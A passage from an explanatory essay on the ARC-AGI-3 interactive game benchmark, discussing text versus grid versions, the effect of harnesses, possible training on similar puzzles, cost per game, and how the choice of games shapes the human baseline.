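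The way a game looks may matter too. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the official test at launch, completed every level of all five, and people had no advantage over it in the number of steps. This suggests that the grids caused much of the difficulty, but the text versions couldn't reproduce all the spatial logic, so they may have been easier.

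The foundation gives a reason to doubt that perception was the main obstacle. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness from Duke University and 97.1% with it, although it received the same kind of grid both times. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that people had built their own strategies into the harness and that these didn't transfer. This is a fair objection to counting every harness as part of the model's intelligence, but it applies less to GPT-6 Astra's adapter, which preserves the model's own reasoning and doesn't contain a strategy for the games.

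Given these results, it is misleading to attribute a failure to "the model" without saying what it could remember and which tools it had. If a model succeeds with general-purpose software, the two together can learn the game, but if it fails, the software alone may have caused the failure.

### Practice on similar games

How unfamiliar a game is depends on what the player has seen before. The foundation describes how a developer could have an AI generate millions of puzzles similar to those in a test, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The test puzzles would still be new, but the model would have seen many like them. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its earlier tests, whose puzzles don't respond to the player. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that these tests assign to numbers,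 although the prompt mentioned neither the tests nor the colours.

The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are different from the public ones and harder. This prevents a model from replaying known solutions, but it can't prevent a company from training the model on other games that come without instructions. A high score shows that a model can work out this kind of game the first time it sees one, but not how much practice it needed to develop that skill, which Chollet's definition also requires us to measure.

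People have practised too, since most adults have played games. Dubey and colleagues mention that players often expect a game to have a goal and expect to progress by moving upwards and to the right. The foundation's participants had not trained on these particular games, but they had decades of experience with objects, buttons and screens.

Counting actions also leaves out the effort between them. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. The human players played about nine games per session, at a cost of around $15 per game before bonuses. Thinking longer before each move helps save moves, and the score doesn't penalise it. The people had limited time and earned their bonuses for solving games, so they had less reason to limit their clicks. The model did use fewer actions, but that doesn't mean it learned with less effort overall.

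### Whose idea of unfamiliar

Perhaps the most important limitation is that the games are unfamiliar in ways that suit people. ARC-AGI-3 removes recognisable pictures and cultural conventions, but keeps persistent objects and simple physics. Dubey and colleagues' results suggest that people can manage fairly well without the pictures and conventions, but need the objects and physics more.

They also revised or dropped games that too few people could solve. This was reasonable, since they wanted tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. But it means that the 100% figure for humans is partly a result of how they chose the games, so it can't be evidence that people cope with unfamiliar rules in general.

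The same choice affects how we should interpret the AI models' success. They now match or exceed the human baseline on new games that follow human expectations about objects and space. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and thought the key unknown was how robust the model's rule-building is. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score, but also that users were finding faults in the same model.

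Researchers could test robustness by altering these games as Dubey and colleagues altered theirs, adding decoys or making identical objects look different. Judging by the earlier experiment, people would do much worse than on the original games. If the models did better than people on the altered games, their skill at learning rules would extend beyond the human expectations built into the originals. If they did worse than people, we would still need to check whether the harness limited what they could remember before concluding that they learn poorly.
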